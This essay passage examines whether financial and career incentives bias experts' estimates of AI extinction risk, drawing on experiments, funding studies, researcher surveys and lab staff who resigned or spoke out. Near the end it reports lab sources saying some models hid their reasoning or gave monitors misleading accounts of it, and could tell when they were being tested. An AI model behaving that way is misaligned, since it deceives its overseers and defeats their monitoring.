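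Across four experiments with 1,114 people, participants were right 78.1% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 69.8% when it was threatening. The gap ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the experiment, and was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest.

Paying people more for correct answers made them try harder, but in three of the four experiments it reduced neither their errors nor their wishful thinking. In the fourth, participants judged whether a picture contained more red or blue dots, with no time limit. A larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted the dots, but had no effect on those who never did. Money seems to help only when extra effort can make the evidence clearer.

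Other tests found no wishful thinking. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments to some participants as losses and to others as gains. The loss group showed a wishful bias of about 14 points, while the gain group leaned about 5 points the other way, towards expecting no gain. Earlier experiments had mostly offered gains, with mixed results. Increasing the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made participants more anxious but had no clear effect on the bias.

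An AI catastrophe would be a loss for everyone, so wishful thinking should lower the estimates of safety researchers, company staff and superforecasters alike, and can't explain why safety researchers give high ones. But some participants consistently expected the worst, perhaps to avoid disappointment, and such people might be unusually common in a field devoted to disasters. Fear of losing unvested shares that she already thinks of as hers could distort an engineer's beliefs more than hope of a larger fortune. The experiments give no reason to assume that ten times as many shares would produce ten times the bias, although results with £5 at stake are a poor guide to the effect of $10 million.

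### Analysts and economists

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and find out within months whether they were right. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied the careers of roughly 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Brokerage firms rewarded both accuracy and optimism. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely to move to a more prestigious firm. After controlling for accuracy, analysts who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less when analysts covered companies whose shares their firm was helping to sell, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

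If employers reward optimism even where everyone can check the forecasts, they could also do so where nobody can. However, these percentages measure how much firms rewarded optimistic analysts. They don't show how much the rewards changed anyone's forecasts, because the better jobs may have gone to analysts who were already optimistic.

Horton, Serafeim and Wu avoided this problem in *Career concerns of banking analysts* by comparing the same analysts' forecasts for different banks. For banks that might later employ them, analysts' first forecasts of the year were relatively optimistic and their last were relatively pessimistic, which makes it easier for a bank to beat expectations. Their forecasts for other banks did not follow this pattern, so temperament can't explain it. The pattern looks more like strategic reporting than motivated reasoning, because analysts who sincerely believed their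 biased forecasts would be unlikely to switch from optimism to pessimism every year.

Career incentives can also push people towards or away from the consensus, whatever it is. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts than experienced analysts who were equally accurate. Economic forecasters who want publicity have the opposite incentive. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum argued that being right makes a forecaster famous only if everyone else is wrong. In twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth, they found that forecasters in the kinds of firm that depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, although the consensus was more accurate than almost all of them.

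This might help explain why public estimates of AI risk vary so much. A doctoral student looking for her first job has good reason to stay close to the prevailing view in her field, while a well-known commentator may gain more from an estimate of 99% or zero than from one of 7%. These incentives would narrow or widen the spread of estimates without necessarily changing the average.

### Research that industry pays for

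Medicine has the most evidence on funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

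The source of funding can affect results even among trials that all receive industry money. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for, and in 80% of those where it shared the cost. Some smaller comparisons show larger gaps. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that declared no industry money. The ratio is about 17, but with so few reviews the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 127.

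None of these figures separates changes in judgment from other effects of incentives. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, compare a new drug with a weak competitor, or leave failed trials unpublished. Scientists who work on such trials can contribute to a biased literature without believing anything false. A funder of AI research could similarly bias the literature by choosing which dangers its grantees look for.

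Bias can also run in a less obvious direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that these cholesterol drugs appeared to work better in animal studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28. The difference in conclusions may be chance. If it is real, sponsorship affected researchers' conclusions more than their data.

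### When advisers declare their interests

Declaring a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make advice worse. In an experiment published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could inspect the jar closely gave them suggestions. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

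The guessers discounted advice they knew was biased, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. An AI researcher who discloses her shares or grants before estimating the risk therefore helps her listeners only if they discount her estimate by enough and the disclosure doesn't make her feel freer to exaggerate.

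### Climate scientists and the charge of alarmism

Climate scientists, like AI safety researchers now, have long been accused of exaggerating a danger to attract grants. Some of their predictions are now old enough to check. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded that scientists had, if anything, been too cautious. Official assessments had underestimated several effects of warming, including sea level rise. Brysse and her colleagues suggested that scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they tend to err "on the side of least drama".

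Later checks found that the temperature predictions were roughly right. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, rising to 14 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the expected and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on temperature.

So these checks show no sign that grants made climate scientists exaggerate warming. This is good evidence that a field can depend on public concern and still make sober predictions. But climate scientists had well-understood physics, a century of measurements, and hostile critics looking for every mistake. AI safety researchers also have hostile critics, but they have no such record of measurements. The closest parallel is that the tournament's AI experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve, though people who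 underestimate progress can still exaggerate the danger.

### Comparing these effects with the eightfold gap

A change from 46% to 54% and a change from 0.38% to 3% are easier to compare as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is odds of 0.0038 / 0.9962 = 0.0038, and the experts' median of 3% is odds of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031. The odds ratio is 0.031 / 0.0038, or about 8.

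If the debaters' gap of 7.2 points is centred on 50%, it runs from 46.4% to 53.6%. The odds rise from 0.87 to 1.16, a ratio of about 1.3. The table converts some of the other results to odds ratios in the same way and shows how each ratio would change an estimate of 0.38%.

| Comparison | Lower and higher figure | Odds ratio | 0.38% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters' factual beliefs, by side | 46.4% and 53.6% | 1.3 | 0.51% |
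| Correct answers, threatening and harmless patterns, four experiments | 69.8% and 78.1% | 1.5 | 0.59% |
| The same, in the experiment with the largest effect (high bonus) | 60.3% and 77.3% | 2.2 | 0.85% |
| Results favouring the sponsor, shared and industry-only funding | 80% and 92% | 2.9 | 1.1% |
| Tournament medians | 0.38% and 3% | 8.1 | 3% |

Only the first three rows measure the effect of a random change in incentives, and all three effects are far smaller than the tournament gap of 8. About seven effects the size of the debaters', multiplied together, would produce that gap. The debaters' ratio also compares two groups with opposite incentives. If AI experts had such an incentive and superforecasters had none, the ratio between their estimates would be only about 1.2.

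The comparison assumes that bias multiplies the odds, which nobody has tested. If bias adds percentage points instead, the debaters' 7.2 points are far more than the 2.6 points between the tournament's medians. Bias can't add the same number of points to every estimate, since experts and superforecasters agreed that the chance of extinction from natural causes was about 0.004%. But few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.4% and 3%. Someone who thinks only that extinction from AI is "unlikely but possible" could write down either number, and a slight preference might decide which.

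The debaters' bias also varied a great deal between topics. On whether to hire private military companies to fight terrorists, it was more than three times the average. A gap three times the average, centred on 50%, would have an odds ratio of about 2.4. AI risk could be another topic on which people easily persuade themselves.

The debaters had also held their positions for only fifteen minutes. A safety researcher or company engineer may spend years choosing what to read and whom to talk to, and small biases could accumulate over that time or soon reach a limit. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people deceive themselves freely, but only up to a point set by how clear the evidence is. On that theory, the number of years would matter less than how vague the evidence is.

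The best reason to expect a larger bias than the experiments found is that the evidence on AI extinction is extremely vague. A researcher who wants to be accurate has no dots to count, and she won't face an embarrassing result if she is wrong about 2100. Identity should also make the bias worse. Among the debaters, the gap between left-wing and right-wing participants in factual beliefs shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 during the debates, in which many of them had to argue against their own politics. The gap between the assigned sides mostly remained. Schwardmann and colleagues think that disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for their position, as the public defenders of AI safety and of AI companies both do.

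Other features of AI risk should make the bias smaller. Most researchers are not advocates trying to win a debate, and many studied the arguments before their jobs depended on them. Their incentives also conflict, whereas the debaters had one simple goal. The same researcher may want grants that favour alarm, fear looking foolish if she sounds alarmed, and hope that her children will be safe.

How these differences balance out is a matter of judgment. If the incentives specific to AI experts tripled the odds, which is more than the randomised studies in the table found, 0.38% would become 1.1%. Something else would still have to multiply the odds by 2.7 to bring that to 3%.

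## Estimates compared across employers

Debaters and students argued for a side for minutes or days. Surveys can compare people whose careers have rewarded different answers for years, although these people weren't randomly assigned to their careers. If incentives are the main influence on estimates, people with opposite incentives should give different estimates. The table shows how each reward would change a group's estimates if it were the main influence.

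| Reward | Academics | Most industry staff | Frontier lab staff | Policy researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grants favour high estimates | Higher only for those with such grants | Little change | Little change | Higher |
| Shares and careers favour low estimates | Slightly lower where industry funds them | Lower | Lowest | Little change |
| Companies profit from alarm | Little change | Little change | Higher | Little change |

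If owning valuable shares biases frontier lab staff, they should give lower estimates of AI risk than academics do. If alarm is profitable for the labs, their staff should give higher ones. Policy researchers should give the highest estimates if safety grants matter most, because those grants support some of their institutes. These differences should be easy to see, since an incentive that tripled the odds would raise a group's median estimate from 5% to 14%.

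### Academia and industry in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

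Each respondent saw one of three questions about catastrophe. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%. It was also 5% for the version with a 100-year limit, and 10% for the version in which people would be unable to control the AI.

Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. The industry median should have been lower if industry pay strongly favoured low estimates, and higher if industry staff helped their employers by warning about AI risk.

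In another question, respondents divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the median answers.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

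Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic about good outcomes and no less worried about the worst one. If working in industry biases people, it may inflate the benefits they expect without changing how dangerous they think AI is. Selection could explain the difference just as easily, since people who expect AI to do a lot of good have more reason to build it.

Estimates varied less by employer than by where people had studied. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. The median was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. As with Field's respondents, we can't tell whether thinking about the subject made people more worried or whether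 people who were already worried thought about it more.

The survey also counts against the theory that safety grants produce the high estimates, because few of the respondents can have depended on them. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of these machines, as nearly every safety researcher would. Respondents who had at most discussed the subject a few times still gave a median of 5%. That is close to the tournament experts' 3% for extinction alone, so researchers evidently don't need a safety grant to estimate a few per cent. However, people who have barely considered a question can only guess, and changes of wording can move their answers a great deal.

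### The doubled median of 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after excluding people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the broadest extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

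Opinion had moved less than this suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, similar to the result Scott Alexander cites, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Portfolio reports totals without breaking them down by employer. It also warns that frontier labs are probably under-represented, because they publish less and less at the conferences and in the journals where AI Impacts finds people to survey. A lab that restricts publication, as Google DeepMind reportedly has, also removes its staff from any survey that finds people through their papers. The sample therefore has the poorest coverage of the employees with the most valuable shares.

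Respondents also said what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current speed. A breakdown of these answers by employer would be especially useful because, if incentives mainly affect what staff conclude from their estimates, answers about speed should differ between employers even where median estimates of extinction risk do not.

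### Who paid for the surveys

Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Critics therefore suspect that the survey has the same bias they see in safety researchers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who expect doom, and he disliked having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics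 scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected other busy people did the same, which would leave a sample of more junior researchers and people eager to give their opinions.

Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the FAQ, she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to go out of her way to please funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, to persuade people with no special interest in the subject to reply. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to the donors to reintroduce it.

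Her point about the payments is a good one. The ease of finding money is a weaker defence, since funders may give readily to AI Impacts because they like the questions it asks. A funder can influence a survey through the choice of subject even if nobody tampers with the answers.

A slanted questionnaire would affect the level of the estimates more than the comparison between employers. Academics and industry researchers answered the same questions and received the same $50 whatever they wrote. Leading questions should have raised both medians, so they can't easily explain why the two were equal.

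Refusals like Dietterich's could also have raised the level of the estimates. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll of people who had not replied, about 10% of whom gave reasons connected with their opinions, though she doubts that the true share is so high. If it is, these objectors make up 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5% of everyone invited, since 85% did not reply. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents think like the people who replied, the corrected median is the answer at (0.5 − 0.085) / 0.915, or about the 45th percentile of the replies. AI Impacts reports that this answer was still 5%. The median would fall only if objectors were considerably more common than in Grace's poll, or if the other non-respondents were much less worried than the respondents.

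University College London instead surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Grace criticises the survey for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, though she is hardly neutral about a competing survey.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, as many of AI Impacts' respondents seem to. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Few researchers in the London survey brought up extinction unprompted, which a journalist might easily misread as meaning that few think it possible.

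Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The 56% figure combines all the experts, so it can't be used to compare employers. The experts could be more hopeful because they know the technology or because they make a living from it.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

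The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. AI Impacts instead writes to every author it can find. LEAP's approach brings in policy researchers and economists as well as people who build AI. When the first results came out, the panel had 60 superforecasters, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, from organisations as different as Brookings, RAND, AI Now and Epoch AI.

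The institute compared every pair of expert groups on its questions about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The institute judged this close enough to chance to conclude that the professions did not differ systematically. The same people answered all the questions, so a few members with unusual views could have produced several of the extra differences.

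This is some evidence against the common belief that company employees expect much faster progress than economists do. But the questions were about topics such as mathematics, drug discovery and self-driving cars rather than danger, so safety grants and share options gave respondents little reason to bias their answers.

Expectations about progress affect estimates of catastrophe. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Professions that agree about the speed of progress therefore have one less reason to disagree about the danger. They could still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the systems. The institute's summary gives the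 catastrophe forecasts only for the experts as a whole, not for each profession.

The 2022 tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about the speed of progress. The LEAP experts' median was lower even assuming rapid progress, despite four more years of advances in AI. The questions were not identical, but part of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed rather than from experts changing their minds. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, whereas LEAP deliberately recruited across professions.

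LEAP's superforecasters are its closest approximation to a group whose living does not depend on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers with the experts' in April and May 2026. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Nine months earlier, the superforecasters had expected a smaller impact. On a ten-point scale, the difference between the groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. New evidence about what AI can do explains this change better than professional rewards do, because people without those rewards would have had no reason to move towards forecasts inflated by them.

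The groups differed more on whether AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years. About 70% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts. This gap would appear if the experts' profession mildly rewarded pessimism, but also if experts knew of more ways for things to go wrong.

### The missing frontier lab staff

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The other 56 might work at a start-up or a large bank, and an engineer at a bank has no Anthropic shares and no colleagues who debate extinction. AI Impacts also uses a single category for industry, and its sample probably contains too few people from the frontier labs. The equal medians are therefore evidence against a bias in industry generally, but little evidence about the employees critics usually have in mind.

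The labs seem to differ from the rest of industry, at least in their leaders' views. Those leaders have predicted that AI will reach or exceed human level between 2026 and 2029. In the first LEAP survey, the average expert expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, according to the corrected wording quoted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If the leaders' staff share their views, an average for all of industry would hide the difference between the labs and other companies.

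Public statements by lab staff mostly point to high estimates. Evan Hubinger's warning is one example. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called this "ridiculously high". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, went further and claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

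Yet an OpenAI researcher had guessed that most lab staff did not take such talk seriously. Each man may be describing his own colleagues accurately. Engineers who aren't worried have little reason to say so publicly, so the people who volunteer alarming estimates are not a random sample.

Longer interviews can record the reasoning behind these beliefs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from frontier companies and universities about AI that improves itself. The sample is so small that leaving out two or three people could change the typical answer in each group.

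### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose academics have a median estimate of 5% and incentives have doubled the median among frontier lab staff to 10%. The 2023 survey provides realistic figures for this case, because its extinction questions had medians of 5% and 10%. About 41% of respondents answered at least 10% on a question with a median of 5%, compared with about 51% on the question with a median of 10%. A survey of the two groups would therefore need a sample large enough to distinguish 41% from 51%.

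Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The standard values for these two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.51 × 0.49) / (0.51 − 0.41)² ≈ 390.

The doubled median here means that only ten more people in every hundred answered 10% or above. If every answer had doubled, a method that used all the answers instead of one cut-off could work with perhaps half as many people.

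The 2023 survey had about 2,600 answers to its extinction questions, enough to detect such a difference between academia and industry if at least 210 or so came from industry. LEAP's 20 lab employees are far too few. Comparing them with the panel's other 319 experts would reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more, such as 41% against 71%. Even with an enormous comparison group, a survey would need replies from about 200 lab employees to detect the smaller difference. At a response rate of 10%, its organisers would have to write to 2,000 of them, and their employers might object.

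### How equal medians can arise

When respondents answer in round numbers, the median can hide a real effect even in a large survey. Only about 41% of the 2023 respondents gave 10% or more on a question with a median of 5%. An incentive could have moved another eight people in every hundred from 5% to 20% without raising the median to 10%, though the mean would have risen by more than a percentage point. Comparing the full distribution of answers between employers would catch effects that comparing medians misses.

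Opposite incentives within one group can also cancel out. A frontier lab employs engineers whose shares give them a reason to play down the risk, and safety researchers whose work matters more if the risk is high. If half the staff skewed their answers down and half skewed them up, the median might not change even though nearly everyone's answer was biased. Academics are not a neutral comparison group either, since many take money from large technology companies and others depend on safety grants.

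The hardest problem is that people choose employers that fit their beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that academics' median risk estimate is 10%, and that a lab founded with safety as its stated aim attracts people whose median is 20%. If holding shares in the lab and working in its culture then halve their estimates, their median will also be 10%. A survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though incentives had halved the estimates at the lab.

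Selection can also create a difference between employers when incentives have no effect. For example, a company whose leaders dismiss talk of extinction may attract people who already put the risk at 1%. Separating the effects of selection and incentives would require a survey that followed the same people as they joined or left employers.

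## What people say when their incentives change

When someone changes jobs, their incentives change much faster than their knowledge. An engineer knows almost the same things about AI the day after she resigns as the day before. If her shares had kept her quiet without changing her beliefs, she should now say publicly what she used to tell her friends. If they had biased her beliefs, her private estimate of the risk should rise once she no longer owns them. If she had exaggerated the danger to help her employer, her public estimate should fall.

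Comparing a person's risk estimates before and after a job change becomes less reliable with time, because joining or leaving a lab also changes whether they see its unreleased models. The comparison also requires an estimate from before the change, and few people published one.

### People who resigned and warned

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In 2015 the New Yorker had quoted him as expecting AI to match people no sooner than 2070. When he left Google, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Prospect reported that when the BBC's Newsnight asked him in September 2026 about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, he called it "not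 unreasonable".

Hinton changed his mind early in 2023, while he was still employed by Google. His job evidently didn't stop him from becoming alarmed, though by his own account it limited what he felt able to say. Resigning probably cost him little money, because he was close to retirement and he and two of his students had sold a small company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. Saying that part of him now regretted his life's work was probably harder. He gained a larger audience, but he had already won the Turing Award, so a wish for attention is a weaker explanation for his warning than it would be for an unknown researcher's.

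People can also adjust an estimate for reasons unrelated to pay. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10% to 20% to account for colleagues who thought it was lower.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI risk at a non-profit before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and at that time he expected artificial general intelligence around 2050. By June 2024, two months after he left OpenAI, he put the chance of it arriving by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, the New York Times reported. He had refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and expected to lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later let him keep the equity, but his refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he made it.

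Kokotajlo was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, so neither joining nor leaving can have caused the worry. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. This gave him a reason to defend the scenario's timeline, but by the end of 2025 he had moved his own forecast for artificial general intelligence to around 2030 because progress looked slower than in the scenario. His new reputation didn't stop him from revising his timeline, but it might still make it harder for him to say publicly that the danger is small.

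### Jacob Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that staff earn no shares until they have worked there for six months. He would have reached that point two months later, shortly before the company's stock market listing. The size of his grant isn't public. As a hypothetical example, if he had been granted 100,000 shares, earned evenly over four years, the eighth he would have earned by six months would have been worth just over $1 million at the offer price of $83.

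Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. On 9 November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked him on stage why he had not given them up. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to unnamed AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)).

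Reich thought Coxon's OpenAI shares might undermine his credibility. But Coxon's warnings could lower OpenAI's value as easily as raise it, so a listener can infer very little from the stake. The pledge ends Coxon's personal interest in the share price but gives the same interest to whichever safety groups receive the money.

The pledge is more informative about the influence of an audience. Coxon had publicly considered the question and decided to keep the money, but he reversed that decision within days. He may simply have come to agree with Reich, but the ridicule probably helped. If an audience can move someone to give away a possible fortune, it could also move him to state a forecast more strongly.

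Coxon gave no probability before or after he resigned, so it is hard to say whether his view of the risk changed. He had chosen Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, so he was probably already concerned when he joined. He told Mills that he finally left because of the pressure to compete and because models were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when they were being tested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but thought that it might. At Stanford he was unsure that leaving had been right, and thought he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. He did not rule out going back.

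Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. That would be strategic reporting, and the labs' public statements would understate how dangerous their leaders believe AI is. But Coxon is only one witness, and because he is alarmed himself, he may have remembered the frightening conversations best.

### Warning without leaving

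Evan Hubinger has kept his job at Anthropic and, presumably, his shares. He joined in 2023 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where pessimism about AI is normal, so he was worried before he had equity. In November 2025 he wrote that making AI systems reliably do what people intend was still a hard, unsolved problem. When Coxon later resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The share price at least doubled between those two statements, and Hubinger didn't become any more reassuring.

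His estimate of over 10% probably did him little harm inside the company, because his chief executive had already given a higher one. A year earlier, Dario Amodei had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, although he did not define the event or give a date. Saying that the company had no plan was riskier, because investors could hold that against Anthropic in particular. But Anthropic does not seem to have punished him, and if he expected that, he took a smaller risk than outsiders supposed.

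In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that there was "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter gives no probability of catastrophe, so someone could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

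Signers also risked little. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, and no signer was asking for a slowdown now. At a company whose chief executive has signed, an ambitious employee may even want his name on the list. Coxon said at Stanford that the companies pay lip service to slowing down so that worried staff don't leave in large numbers. If he is right, the endorsements are some evidence that employees are worried, because a company needn't appease people who aren't.

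The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter had thirteen signatories, and no company backed it. A later appeal drew 1,171, partly because signing was less risky and the request was milder. Staff may also have become more worried, but we can't tell from the number of signatures by how much.

The 76 signatories who added personal comments went further than their employers had, under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Matthew Rahtz, who evaluates AI systems at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock even after three years in the job. The commenters make up about 6% of the signatories and presumably include the most worried.

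### Anonymous staff in November

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills writes that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Sources told her that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

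Unlike Coxon, these people could not have been seeking fame, since Mills did not name them. They may still have wanted to influence their employers or the government. Those who worked at Anthropic also risked lowering the value of their own shares, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees could not sell most of theirs until spring. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price for the first time that morning, before the market opened. Trouble at Nvidia had also unsettled investors that week, so Mills's article may not have been the cause.

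These sources also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with how severe the risks were. Such criticism would be strange in an advertisement, though a sceptic might still say that "too powerful to release" is ideal publicity for an AI company. The claim that leaders were out of touch seems to conflict with Coxon's account of executives who are privately afraid, but the two accounts may describe different executives. The companies did not express the same alarm as the sources. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

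The larger weakness is that nobody knows how typical the sources are. Even if all two dozen worked at Anthropic, they would be fewer than one in 200 of its staff. Mills does not say how many people she approached or how many told her they weren't worried. Her sources also didn't estimate the chance of extinction. An employee could refuse to release a model because it would help criminals break into banks, and still think extinction very unlikely.

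The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, said that attitudes among the lab staff he knew began to change in June, and he attributed this to what they had seen in internal tests. Anthropic's share price roughly tripled between February and the November listing. If shares mainly determined what staff believed, their worry should have fallen over those months. It seems to have risen, so the new evidence had a stronger effect than the shares did. The shares may still have had some effect, since staff without them might have become even more alarmed.

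### People who became less worried

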